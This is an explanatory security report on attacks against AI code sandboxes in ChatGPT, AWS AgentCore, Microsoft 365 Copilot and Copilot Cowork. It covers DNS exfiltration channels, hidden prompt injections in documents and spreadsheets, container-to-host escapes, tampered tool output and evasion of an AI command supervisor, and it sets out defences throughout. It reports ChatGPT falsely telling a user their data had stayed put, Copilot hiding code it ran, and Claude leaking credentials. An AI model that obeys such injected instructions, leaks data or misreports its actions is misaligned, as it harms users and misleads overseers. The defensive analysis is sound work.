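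The answer to a lookup can also carry data into the container, because the attacker's server can return an address whose numbers encode part of an instruction. Code in the container reads the numbers, carries out the instruction, and puts the result into its next lookups. The attacker can't start the exchange, so the code has to keep making lookups to check for new instructions. This gives the attacker a command-and-control channel, a two-way link for sending instructions and receiving results, even though the container never connects to the attacker's machine.

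Intruders used DNS to steal data long before chatbots existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let hidden instructions make Claude Code leak secrets from a programmer's own computer through DNS. Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025. ChatGPT's container also needed protection against DNS leaks, as skadilabs' successful lookup of google.com had already suggested.

### A personal doctor that reported to someone else

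Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that the lookups reached outside the sandbox. The attack began when the user pasted a single malicious prompt into a chat. From then on, any message in the conversation could leak. The prompt determined what ChatGPT sent, which could include the user's words, text from uploaded files, or the model's conclusions about them.

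People often copy prompts from websites and forums, so an attacker could present this one as a productivity tip. Check Point Research also suggested disguising it as a way to unlock paid features for free. This disguise suits the prompt because someone who expects a hack won't be surprised by a long block of unreadable text.

With a custom GPT, the user doesn't have to paste in the instructions, because the builder has already written them. The researchers built one that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results containing the patient's name, described some symptoms, and received a medical assessment. The container also sent the name and the assessment to the researchers' server, although OpenAI doesn't give GPT builders access to their users' conversations.

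The user then asked whether the data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT said it hadn't and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

A custom GPT can legitimately send data out through Actions, which connect it to outside services. Before an Action sends data, ChatGPT shows the user the data and its destination and asks for approval. Name lookups don't go through that check, so only the model could have warned the user. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if its container couldn't send data out directly, so it didn't identify the lookups as a transfer that needed to be resisted or approved.

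That explanation is plausible, though the researchers report no test of it, such as trying again after telling the model that lookups leave the container. It also accounts for the denial, since ChatGPT had no record of network traffic and was probably repeating the official description of its container. The model's account was poor evidence of how its sandbox worked, as it had been in 2023, when GPT-4 recited rules and then broke them.

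A better-informed model might still have complied. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The step used an ordinary web request, which any model would recognize as sending data out. But the instruction came from the user, as did Check Point Research's pasted prompt, and Anthropic's safeguards in the model are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for.

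The researchers also used the channel to open a remote shell, a command line inside the container that someone operates from another computer. Commands and results passed directly between the attacker and the container, so the model had no chance to refuse the commands and the user saw nothing in the chat. The shell gave control of only that container, and the researchers report no breakout to the host. But with a working channel, which Bernard had lacked in Copilot's container, an attacker could explore the container and retrieve whatever they found.

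OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its post. The post doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. This is only limited reassurance, because victims would have noticed nothing and the best evidence would be in resolver logs that outsiders can't inspect.

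### What Amazon's "sandbox" setting allowed

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had the same gap in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a product for companies that build their own chatbots and agents. It runs the code that a customer's agent writes, and the customer chooses one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code access to the whole internet, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

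BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in Sandbox mode could look up any public domain name. In its first test, the connection never opened, but the lookup before it reached a server outside AWS. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers built a two-way channel and an interactive shell on top of the lookups. They delivered the attack in a data file with instructions hidden among the rows. The attack depended on the agent reading the file as part of its prompt and writing code that followed the instructions, and the researchers don't report how often a model would do that.

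Each session ran in Firecracker, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. This isolated the session well from the host, and BeyondTrust praised AWS for it, but it did not stop data from leaving through the resolver.

The damage depended largely on cloud permissions. The interpreter acts under a role, which sets the AWS resources it can use in the customer's account. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit let the interpreter read every file store in the account and every password and key in its secrets store, and gave it full access to the DynamoDB database service. The interpreter could also take on roles meant for other parts of AgentCore, one of which may need to fetch passwords that a program for drawing charts does not need. In the demonstration, the researchers listed the account's file stores and took out planted customer records, keys and revenue figures, all through DNS.

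Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same path independently. It noticed that the machine held a link for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage, and reasoned that the machine must therefore be able to look up S3's address. Looking up google.com also worked. Unit 42 also pointed out that the word "sandbox" encourages customers to attach powerful roles that they would never give to code with internet access. If so, the inaccurate label increased the possible damage as well as hiding the risk.

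AWS took more than seven months to settle on an answer:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the lookups |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the same path |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
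| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the path |

AWS rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. In a public statement in March, it said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed name resolution so that code could reach S3. That explains why the machine had to look up Amazon's domain names but not why it had to look up any others, and the change in April further weakened the argument.

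Correcting the documentation helped customers who read it, since they could move sensitive work to VPC mode. In May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* described Sandbox mode as having only "limited external network access" and mentioned S3. Customers can also run an automated check, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails any custom interpreter set to Public or Sandbox mode. The check tests for a private network, so both modes fail by definition, but a customer who had taken the old description literally might be surprised that it treats them alike.

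Rehberger's question about Anthropic's address also applies to the permitted connection to S3. Many customers, potentially including the attacker, keep files there, so code in the sandbox might be able to write to a file store in someone else's account even after DNS is closed.

### How much fits in a lookup

A DNS name can have at most 253 characters. Some of these are needed for the attacker's domain and for numbers that put the pieces back in order. A long name also needs dots, because each part between them can have at most 63 characters. That leaves about 200 characters for data. DNS treats capital and small letters alike, so a cautious attacker would use an alphabet of 32 symbols, each of which carries 5 bits. One lookup then moves 200 × 5 = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so one megabyte (a million bytes) takes 1,000,000 ÷ 125 = 8,000 lookups.

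| Stolen data | Size in bytes | Lookups |
|---|---:|---:|
| An encryption key | 32 | 1 |
| A patient's name and a short assessment | 500 | 4 |
| A spreadsheet | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| A file of the largest size in Rehberger's attack | 30,000,000 | 240,000 |

Real tools can be less efficient. BeyondTrust put at most 60 characters of output in each name, using an alphabet worth 6 bits per character. That is 45 bytes per lookup, or about 22,000 lookups per megabyte. Each answer carried only three characters, but this is workable for an attacker because commands are usually short.

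The spreadsheet is the easy case for a defender. Sending it takes more than 13 minutes at ten lookups a second, and over two hours at one a second. A container that analyses files normally has little reason to look up anything outside the provider's network, so thousands of long names under one domain should stand out. The code also has to use a different name each time, because the resolver might answer a repeated lookup from its stored copy without contacting the attacker's server. A provider can count the distinct names that each container requests under each domain, and stop the container when the count passes a limit.

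An attacker can slow down to stay under the limit, or spread the lookups over several domains. Slowing down reduces how much data the attacker can extract before a temporary container expires. ChatGPT sessions could last several hours, so an attacker limited to one lookup a minute would get perhaps 20 or 30 kilobytes out of a session, which is very little for a database but a lot for text.

Counting DNS lookups can't catch the theft of the encryption key, because the key fits in one name. A rule that raises an alarm at one unfamiliar name might be workable in a container with no other internet access, but the alarm would still come after the key had left. The patient's assessment is nearly as hard to catch. Chatbots make this problem worse because they are good at summarising. A thief using DNS once had to pick out the valuable parts of a long contract or send all of it slowly, but can now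 have the model reduce it to 600 characters, which need five lookups.

### Closing the path, and the cost

The provider can configure its DNS resolver to refuse lookups of outside names. This affects users little, because code in a container that can't connect to outside addresses has almost no legitimate reason to look up outside names. The resolver can still answer for internal services the container needs, such as a package server. Google's Gemini sandbox already worked without outside lookups in 2024.

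Most of the work falls to the provider's engineers, who have to find every name the service depends on. AWS withdrew its first fix within about two weeks, citing only "other factors". The fix may have broken something customers relied on, and a provider should expect a few such problems. It would have fewer if it spent some weeks watching which names containers request before blocking any.

Code that needs the internet requires a different arrangement, such as a proxy that looks up approved names on the container's behalf. AWS customers can get part of this by using VPC mode with a DNS firewall. The customer lists the permitted names, and the firewall blocks the rest. The customer also has to set up and maintain a private network with its own access rules, which is much more work than selecting "Sandbox" from a menu.

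One of AWS's sample designs, *Network architecture*, can set the DNS firewall to enforce the domain list or only to observe lookups. Observing helps the customer build the list, but it doesn't block a secret sent in a single lookup. AWS acknowledges that code can also bypass the firewall by connecting directly to an IP address, which requires no DNS lookup, so the customer has to restrict direct connections separately.

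Narrow permissions limit the loss if all of this fails. An interpreter that analyses sales figures can have its own role with access to only those figures. Someone then has to work out what each agent needs and update that agent's role when its job changes, which probably explains why broad default roles are popular.

Requests to an approved address need a check on the account as well as the destination, which Anthropic's proxy for Cowork now provides. To do this, the proxy has to read traffic that would otherwise stay encrypted on its way to Anthropic, and the provider has to write and maintain the proxy. Anthropic acknowledges the problem with relying on software it writes itself, since its established isolation software had held up across its products but a filter it had built had failed.

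Claude's users can also switch network access off. Claude can then use only the libraries already installed, which is enough for most spreadsheets but not for tasks that need an unusual library. Anthropic's help page says that switching access off "entirely" removes the risk of data leaving the sandbox. A note further down adds that connected services can still communicate whatever the setting, so organisations have to review those separately.

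Some channels don't depend on the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to consider telemetry (the usage and error reports that software sends to its operator) and metadata as well as DNS. By September 2026, lockout timers on a shared server had also proved able to carry messages between sandboxes.

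## June to August 2026: from a Word document to the host machine in Microsoft 365 Copilot

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs presented ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that starts when a user uploads a Word document and asks Copilot to help fill it in. The attacker's code leaves Copilot's container and takes control of the host, which Vaisha Bernard of Eye Security had been unable to do with root access in 2025. By the end of the attack, the attacker can send prompts to that user's Copilot and read the answers.

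Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, lists five flaws. Two were in the Azure product that provides Copilot's sandbox, and three were in a service on the host. The list leaves out the model's tendency to follow instructions in a document, although the attack could neither start nor finish without it. (Callahan (2026), in *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class*, names Dan Avraham as a second presenter. Lahav's *ChatMate* (2026), the abstract for the same talk at the CODE BLUE conference, lists only Lahav, and Microsoft credits only Lahav with finding the host flaw.)

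### From the document to running code

In *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, an attendee's notes on the Black Hat talk, the victim is a man named John. Late on a Friday, he receives a long form from a company he is about to sign a contract with, and he gives it to Copilot to save time. The form looks ordinary to him, but a white rectangle covers a second set of instructions, which Copilot reads along with the visible text.

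Copilot's designers assumed that text in an uploaded document was only information. When Copilot followed that text as instructions, the attacker could decide what it did next in John's conversation. Text-extraction software can remove anything a reader couldn't see, but an attacker can also put instructions in plain view, for example on page 40 of a contract. A stronger control is to limit what Copilot may do after it has read a stranger's document, for example by having it ask John before it searches his mailbox.

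Lahav used a Word document for the demonstration, but any other way of getting instructions to Copilot would have worked. EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used emails. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways to steal data from the same product by email without the user clicking anything. Attackers could therefore still get instructions to Copilot months after Microsoft had fixed the flaws used in the later steps of Lahav's attack.

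The instructions told Copilot to run a program and not to mention it to John. Copilot's refusals did not prevent the attacker's code from running, so Microsoft needed restrictions outside the model that would hold against any program. Many of its restrictions did hold. The code ran under an ordinary account with no internet access and no working name lookups, which closed the DNS channel that had worked in ChatGPT and on AWS. The web proxy that Bernard had noticed in 2025 rejected every request. Lahav also tried to reach other Copilot sessions, on the same account and on different ones, but couldn't.

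### Root in the container

When the container started, a script running as root launched all its other programs. The ordinary account could edit that script. Lahav added instructions to it and, after several failed attempts, got them to run as root without Microsoft's systems detecting a fault and replacing the container.

Whoever built the container assumed that only Microsoft would change its startup script. A file permission that lets only root write to the script would enforce that. In July 2025, Microsoft had fixed Bernard's route to root, which also involved a root process that relied on something the ordinary account could change. That fix evidently didn't lead Microsoft to find the problem with the startup script. An automated check of each finished container image could look for both mistakes by listing everything that root runs and testing whether another account can alter it.

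With root access, Lahav recorded the container's network traffic, which showed that the sandbox was Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a Microsoft product that anyone can rent to run untrusted code. Lahav could now rent the same environment and test it with ordinary scripts instead of going through a chatbot. Microsoft had already announced publicly in November 2024 that Copilot used the product, for more than 400,000 sessions a day (Chu, 2024, *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*).

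### Path traversal on the host

Lahav could also reach a network service from inside the container, which shared enough of the host's network to contact services that Microsoft had meant only for the host. The service didn't authenticate callers, presumably because its developers assumed every caller would be a trusted program on the same machine.

Microsoft could have closed this route by giving the container a fully separate network or by requiring a credential to access the service. It should do both, because a later change to the network settings could expose the service again. In the talk, Lahav recommended holding internal services to the same security standard as those exposed to the internet.

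The service helps containers start quickly by supporting a feature called Artifact Streaming. Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) is Microsoft's product for running containers across many hosts, and its *Release Notes* (2026) describe Artifact Streaming as letting a container start once the most necessary parts of its software have arrived. The service writes small configuration files that specify where the host should download software from. A caller supplies a name, and the service creates a folder with that name and puts a file in it.

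The service didn't check the name, which made path traversal possible. A path gives a file's location, such as a file called "June" in a folder called "reports", and it can include a symbol meaning "go up one folder". Suppose a program stores the files it receives in "reports", and someone submits a name that means "go up one folder, then into payroll". If the program uses the name unchanged, it writes to the payroll folder, using its own permission to do so, which the attacker never had.

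A program can prevent this by working out the full location first and refusing anything outside the intended folder. It can also accept only names made of letters and digits, or choose the names itself. Microsoft knew of the danger, because its documentation for the sandbox product, *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, says that paths in the public file interface can't contain the symbol for going up a folder. But Microsoft left this rule out of a service it didn't expect customers to reach.

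The flaw seemed useless for a while because Lahav couldn't see where the files were going. Lahav assumed they were landing in a neighbouring container and left the project for about a month. The service was actually writing to the host as root. Its error messages differed depending on whether a file already existed, and by checking many possible locations, Lahav found files that a cloud virtual machine creates when it first starts and that an ordinary container doesn't have.

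### From a configuration file to control of the host

Lahav could now create files on the host but couldn't choose their contents. Lahav got around this limit by exploiting two more unchecked assumptions. The service copied the caller's name into the configuration file as if it were a single line of text, so a caller could add settings of their choice by using a name with several lines. The service also didn't check that the file it was writing was where it appeared to be, so Lahav could redirect the write to an existing system file.

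Code in the container could therefore change almost any file on the host with root privileges. Rejecting line breaks in names would have kept the configuration intact, and refusing to follow redirections set up by a container would have protected the system files.

Lahav then changed a file that controls which code Linux programs load as they start. The host starts new programs constantly, so it soon loaded Lahav's code, again as root. Microsoft had relied on the usual rule that only an administrator can edit such a file, but the service had an administrator's rights. A service that only writes download settings needs write access to one folder, and Linux can confine it to that folder even when it runs as root. That restriction wouldn't have fixed the path traversal, but it probably would have prevented anyone from using it to take control of the host.

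ChatMate did not need to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, the other well-known way to get from a container to its host, so patching the kernel would not have stopped it.

A startup process that runs as root and a host service that accepts paths from a container are especially dangerous together. Root access inside a container normally doesn't extend to the host, but it lets an attacker disable any monitoring inside the container, read the container's traffic, and keep a program running that sends requests to the host. If a host service acts on those requests as root, the attacker can use the service's privileges to act outside the container.

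The host service was probably the more serious problem. Lahav had found it before gaining root in Copilot's container, and later attacked it from an ordinary Azure container. As Lahav describes it, the file-writing flaw does not clearly depend on the altered startup script. If it doesn't, the route to the host stayed open after Microsoft fixed the script.

### Which machine Lahav had reached

Hyper-V is Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, and the company describes each session in the sandbox product as "fully isolated by a Hyper-V boundary". Chu had also written that each Copilot conversation got its own isolated session. A breakout to the host seems hard to reconcile with these descriptions.

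The likely explanation is that the host was a virtual machine inside the Hyper-V boundary. Lahav escaped the container into that virtual machine, looked for other customers' containers, and found none. On this reading, the boundary between customers worked. ChatMate reached the host, the outside network and the user's connected services, but not another account. That is a success for Microsoft's design, and the flaw would have been far worse if one host had served many conversations at once.

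Unlike the container, the host had an internet connection. Microsoft had blocked outgoing traffic from the container on the assumption that untrusted code would stay there. A host needs to reach only a short list of destinations to download software and communicate with Azure's control systems. Restricting it to those would have made the escape much less useful, because Lahav would have had no easy way to send anything out.

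### Severity, bounty and patch dates

Microsoft recorded the host flaw as CVE-2026-32193, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Some sources label it "High" and others "Critical", and both are correct because the labels come from different scales. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives it 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scoring system, which counts as High, and rates it Critical on Microsoft's own scale. Lahav's written account uses "High", while Lahav's announcement of the talk, copied in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), uses "Critical".

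The score covers only the step from a container to the host, for an attacker who can already run code in the container. It excludes the Word document at the start of the attack and the emails at the end. Microsoft paid Lahav $48,000 for the finding. Bernard had received nothing for root access in 2025, and the difference gives a fair idea of how much more Microsoft valued the host boundary.

The patch dates also vary between sources, mostly because Microsoft fixed different parts at different times:

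| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Lahav reports the root flaw and the host flaw |
| 19 March | Microsoft fixes the root flaw in the sandbox |
| Mid-April | Microsoft fixes the route to the host |
| 9 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and the security update for AKS customers |

News reports of a June 2026 patch refer to the last of these. Joe Hladik, head of Rubrik Zero Labs, gave the date as mid-March in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026). That date fits only the root flaw.

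Companies that run their own containers on AKS needed to update the software on their hosts, according to the advisory. Copilot's users had nothing to install. According to Lahav, an AKS host was at risk only if the customer had switched on image streaming and was running a container with access to the host's network. An outsider could attack such a host through a web application in that container if they could make the application send requests on their behalf.

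Probably few AKS customers met both conditions, because the streaming feature was still an optional preview when Microsoft published the advisory, and Microsoft tells customers that its AKS previews "aren't meant for production use". But the service behind the feature was running on the hosts under Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used the flaw and thought exploitation unlikely. It released the streaming feature for general use in July, after the fix.

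### A stranger's prompts in the victim's chat

The first use Lahav found for the host's internet connection was copying out documents that users might upload. This was a modest result for so much work, because most of what Copilot can read, including the user's mail, calendar and chats, never passes through the container. For about a week, Lahav thought the attack could go no further.

Lahav then realised that the same connection could carry prompts in. The attacker types a question, and the host puts it in a folder it shares with the container. Code in the container prints the question as ordinary program output, which Copilot reads. Copilot treats the output as instructions because of a prompt in the Word document. It answers the question using John's permissions and passes the answer back into the container. From there, the answer goes to the attacker, who can type another question.

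In the talk's example, the attacker asks what is on John's calendar, learns of a meeting about buying a company, and asks for more about that company. John sees only the completed form. The exchange continues until the conversation reaches its turn limit. The attacker can't destroy or lock John's files because Copilot could not edit them.

Copilot assumed it could act on the program's output, as it had with the Word document, although by this stage the attacker was writing that output. Microsoft can't simply block the output, but the orchestrator can record that a conversation has read a stranger's document. After that, it can refuse to send the contents of emails into the container, or ask the user first. This would interrupt some legitimate work, such as charting figures from an email alongside figures from a supplier's file.

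Lahav advised closely monitoring any session that has handled untrusted input. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's summary for business readers, Fiehler (2026) calls such an attack "nearly impossible to detect". That is true for John, who would see a normal reply, but Microsoft can see much more. An altered startup script, a changed system file, and a host connecting to an unfamiliar address are unusual events on machines it controls. So is a request to fill in a form that leads Copilot to search the calendar and then the mailbox.

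Microsoft had fixed the host flaw before Lahav recorded the full demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection between the host and the attacker. Lahav states that everything else is real. This gap in the evidence is small, because Lahav had already sent documents out through the host's network while the flaw was open.

### Remote prompt execution and Reprompt

Rubrik calls this kind of attack remote prompt execution, after remote code execution, the established term for running programs on someone else's computer. Lahav defines remote prompt execution as the ability to send repeated prompts to a victim's logged-in assistant, receive its output, and adapt the next prompt, with no further action by the victim. Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first documented case.

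Varonis' *Reprompt*, published seven months earlier, describes a very similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. When the user clicked a link, Copilot opened with a prefilled prompt to load a page from the attacker's server and follow the instructions on it. Each page contained instructions to send another piece of information to a given address. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only its first web request, so later requests carried the data out. The exchange continued even if the user closed the chat.

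Varonis wrote that the server could base each request on earlier answers. For example, if an answer revealed the victim's industry, the next request could be about that industry. The example Varonis published is less flexible, with fixed stages that request the time, the user's location, the information Copilot has about the user, and a summary of the user's last conversation.

Lahav accepts that the two attacks are closely related and that adaptive remote control was not new, but claims that they demonstrated different things. In ChatMate, a person types any question and reads Copilot's complete answer, while Reprompt showed an automated server collecting data. Reprompt also used Copilot's normal ability to load web pages, whereas ChatMate had to break out of a sandbox with no internet access.

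Despite that difference, the claim to be the first case of remote prompt execution isn't supported. Lahav's definition requires repeated prompts, output and adaptation, and Varonis described all three. The definition doesn't mention a human operator, a sandbox escape or complete answers. Someone could have replaced Reprompt's server with a human operator without finding a new flaw. There may be even earlier cases. In August 2025, The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which an attacker who knew only a user's email address took over that user's ChatGPT conversations and steered them.

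Rubrik can fairly claim the first public demonstration of a person conversing with someone else's assistant by escaping its sandbox. The distinction is useful to defenders mainly because the fixes differ. Checking every web request would have stopped only Reprompt, and a more secure host service would have stopped only ChatMate.

A later attack on another Microsoft product suggests that an attacker can gain this kind of remote control without reaching the host. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's mail, files and chats. The user installs a Skill (a package of instructions and scripts) that someone has shared online. One of its scripts bypasses the sandbox's network block, collects commands from the attacker's server, runs them, and returns the results.

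The attacker in that case sent commands to the sandbox and didn't need to prompt the model, because programs in the sandbox could query Outlook and other connected services without it. By Lahav's definition this isn't remote prompt execution, since the attacker bypasses the assistant, but there is little practical difference for the person whose email is stolen.

| Attack | How instructions arrived | What the attacker directed | Escape to the host |
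|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research's shell in ChatGPT | Answers to name lookups | Programs in the container | None reported |
| Reprompt | Web pages that Copilot loaded | The assistant | Not needed |
| ChatMate | The host's internet connection | The host, the container and the assistant | Yes |
| Copilot Cowork | A gap in the sandbox's network block | Programs in the sandbox, with access to connected services | None described |

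Microsoft received the Cowork report on 24 June 2026 and had mitigated the flaw by 19 August. PromptArmor had also found that when a suspicious user pressed the stop button, Copilot ended its turn but the attacker's program kept running in the background.

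## August 2026: from a spreadsheet to lasting control of the ChatGPT sandbox

On 5 August 2026, Simcha Kosman presented "A Billion-User Blast Radius: Owning ChatGPT's Secure Sandbox" at Black Hat, the day before Lahav presented ChatMate there. Kosman works for Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 team had studied AWS's sandbox. The attack starts when ChatGPT reads a malicious spreadsheet, which gives the attacker lasting root access inside the container. The attacker then alters the interpreter process so the model receives the attacker's text as if it were the output of its own code. That text leads the model to leak the user's data through other ChatGPT features.

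### The published evidence

Much less is public about this attack than about ChatMate, which has a detailed written account and an advisory from Microsoft. The best source is the AppSec Day Israel (2026) abstract for a repeat of the talk on 6 October. It describes each step in a phrase or two and gives no success rates or test dates. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026), written a week before Kosman spoke and presumably based on the conference programme, called the attack the "Most complete public exploit chain against a production AI platform".

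Dark Reading covered the talk under the headline "Researcher Claims Control of ChatGPT Secure Sandbox", and two security companies cited the article in their own summaries. Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Sandbox Escape at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes the demonstration as a proof of concept, with no CVE number and no confirmed use by attackers, and mentions a forthcoming technical write-up. Its list of steps is largely reconstructed from earlier attacks on similar sandboxes, so it adds little evidence about this one.

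The other summary, by Aviatrix, adds that the attack starts with a link that makes ChatGPT carry out instructions automatically when someone opens it on a Mac or iPhone. It also mentions Gmail and Google Drive as connected services at risk. Both details may be unreliable, because Aviatrix confuses the talk with a separate incident involving OpenAI's own models. Its list of attack techniques also includes two that exist only on Windows, although ChatGPT's container runs Linux.

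| Part of the attack | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A link delivers the first instructions | Aviatrix's summary only |
| A spreadsheet gives lasting root access | The talk's abstract, repeated by Aviatrix |
| The attacker alters the interpreter process | The talk's abstract only |
| Hidden tool calls return the attacker's text | The talk's abstract; Aviatrix describes the effect in general terms |
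| The model hands over data from connected services | Aviatrix's summary; the abstract mentions only "sensitive user data" |
| Data leaves through other ChatGPT features | The talk's abstract |

Black Hat describes its briefings as peer-reviewed, so its reviewers evidently found the proposal credible. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't show how reliably each step worked or whether it still worked in August. A recording of the talk would help. According to Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026*, a study of talks at the summer's security conferences, Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 briefings in 2025 but took seven months to release the recordings publicly. On that schedule, Kosman's talk would appear in about March 2027.

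OpenAI does not appear to have publicly responded to the talk, confirmed any of the steps it described, or announced a fix. Aviatrix lists an OpenAI response among its sources but reports nothing from it. The lack of a CVE number means little, because OpenAI can fix its own servers without asking customers to install anything. It may have closed some of the gaps before August, as it closed the DNS channel weeks before Check Point Research described it.

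### The four defences

AppSec Day Israel's abstract lists three defences OpenAI had placed around the code: full network isolation, strict limits on how long code could run, and an AI supervisor that filtered every command. Different customers also had separate containers, which provided a fourth defence. With these in place, taking over a container and extracting sensitive data from it "seemed impossible".

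Unlike the other three, the AI supervisor is a model that reads commands and estimates whether they are harmful, so it can misjudge any of them. A network block, by contrast, applies to every connection, whatever its purpose. Kosman's attack got past the supervisor.

A year earlier, Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, had told the same conference that checks of this kind are statistical and offer no hard guarantee, and concluded that "Every guardrail can and will be bypassed". This may be too strong for a particular guardrail over a particular month, but it is the right assumption for a provider to design around. The supervisor can stop careless attackers and produce a useful record of what ran, but the restrictions behind it still have to hold when it approves something hostile.

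A supervisor also delays every command and will sometimes block a legitimate one. Making it stricter lets fewer attacks through but blocks more of the work people use ChatGPT for.

The network block and the separate containers restrict where code can go, the time limits restrict how long it runs, and the supervisor inspects commands sent to the container. None of these four defences controls what the container's output can lead the model to do, and the model may have access to the user's email.

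### Lasting root access from a spreadsheet

In June 2024, Park's workbook had caused only an error in ChatGPT's interpreter process. But according to AppSec Day Israel, abusing the way ChatGPT parsed Kosman's spreadsheet produced "persistent, unmonitored root execution". The abstract doesn't identify the parser or explain how the attack gained root.

Aizen and skadilabs had both found it hard to get root access in this container. A mistake in one of the helper programs that run there as root could have provided it, but there is no public evidence that Kosman exploited such a mistake.

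The failed assumption was that reading a spreadsheet is safer than running a program. A provider can open each upload in a separate, empty container, under an account with few permissions, and pass only the table of values to the main container. An attacker who took over the parser would then control a container with nothing else in it, which the provider could delete seconds later.

This works well for a question about last quarter's sales, but less well when the user wants the same workbook back with one column corrected, because a plain table of values has lost the formulas, charts and formatting. A provider could keep the original in the separate container and edit it there. But that container would have to last longer, and the edited workbook could still be malicious when someone opened it elsewhere.

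Time limits did not prevent lasting control either. Stopping a program doesn't undo its changes, and an attacker's code may need only a moment to make one that lasts.

Persistence can therefore take two forms. The attacker's program may keep running in the background, as in Park's demonstration. A provider can deal with that by tracking every process that a request starts and ending them all when the request ends. The attacker may instead change a program that is supposed to keep running, such as the interpreter process, which stays alive between requests. There may then be no suspicious process for a time limit to stop.

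Restarting the interpreter would remove a change that existed only in its memory, but it might not help against an attacker with root, who could also have altered the files the interpreter starts from. The reliable fix is to discard the container and start another from a clean image.

The new container needs the user's files to continue the task, and one of those files is the malicious spreadsheet. If the provider copies it across unchanged and parses it the same way, the attack happens again. To prevent this, the provider has to fix the parser, convert the file to a safer format, or leave it out. The user also loses whatever the interpreter held in memory, so the model has to repeat its earlier work.

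"Lasting" is a more accurate word for this access than "permanent", because the abstract describes nothing that survives the loss of the container. Several hours is still plenty of time for a user to upload more documents.

### How control of the container became influence over the model

The interpreter process both runs the model's code and returns its printed output, which the model reads as the result of its tool call. This arrangement depends on the returned text being what the code produced.

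That assumption fails once an attacker can alter the interpreter process. AppSec Day Israel's abstract describes Kosman changing the running process. From then on, the model could write correct, harmless code and still receive an answer the attacker had chosen.

Suppose a user asks which product's sales fell most between two quarters, and the correct answer is kettles, down 18%. The model writes code to compare the quarters. An altered interpreter process could return "toasters" instead. It could also return the right answer with a note that the figures are out of date and that a newer version is in the user's cloud storage. Either reply comes from the expected container, in the expected format, just after the model submits its code.

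The tool's reply is the model's only evidence of what the spreadsheet contains. The model might detect an absurd answer, such as a negative sales figure, but it has no basis for rejecting a plausible one, such as "toasters".

Running the same code again in a clean container and comparing the results would be a better check than a digital signature. A signature could prove which container sent the reply, but the altered process would send false replies from the genuine container. Rerunning the code would roughly double the computation, and some legitimate programs give a different result each time because they use random numbers or the current time. A provider might reasonably reserve this check for results about to trigger something important, such as a payment or an email.

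Kosman used this position to target hidden tool calls, which the model makes while it is still reasoning. The abstract calls the technique a "Reasoning Injection Attack". The attacker gives the model false evidence partway through its reasoning, rather than editing the reasoning directly.

The model reads the note about a newer file in a hidden call, while it is choosing its next step, and may open the user's cloud storage before it starts writing its answer. This helps the attacker, because a user who saw the note might wonder where it had come from.

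ChatGPT's Activity panel might not reveal the tampering, even if Willison was right that the model can't fake its logs, because an accurate log can still contain a false result. For our user, the panel would presumably show sensible code followed by "toasters". A log of commands helps an investigator only if they also consider that the machine may have returned false output.

Instructions hidden in a document can have a similar effect, but their author has to write them in advance. An altered interpreter process receives all the code the model sends, so the attacker can tailor each reply to the task. The process can also leave most results alone and interfere once, late in the conversation, when the user trusts the answers. Scanning the upload for suspicious sentences wouldn't find the attacker's text, because it is generated later.

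ChatMate also sent prompts through program output, but it relied on the Word document to make Copilot follow them. Kosman's attack changed the process that returned the output, so the results of the model's own code were no longer reliable either.

A model that perfectly followed OpenAI's rule about instructions in tool output would resist some of these attacks, such as a sentence ordering it to search the user's email. But it would still report toasters, since a sales figure is the kind of information it is supposed to use. The note about a newer file falls between these cases, because it contains no order but a helpful model might still decide to fetch the file.

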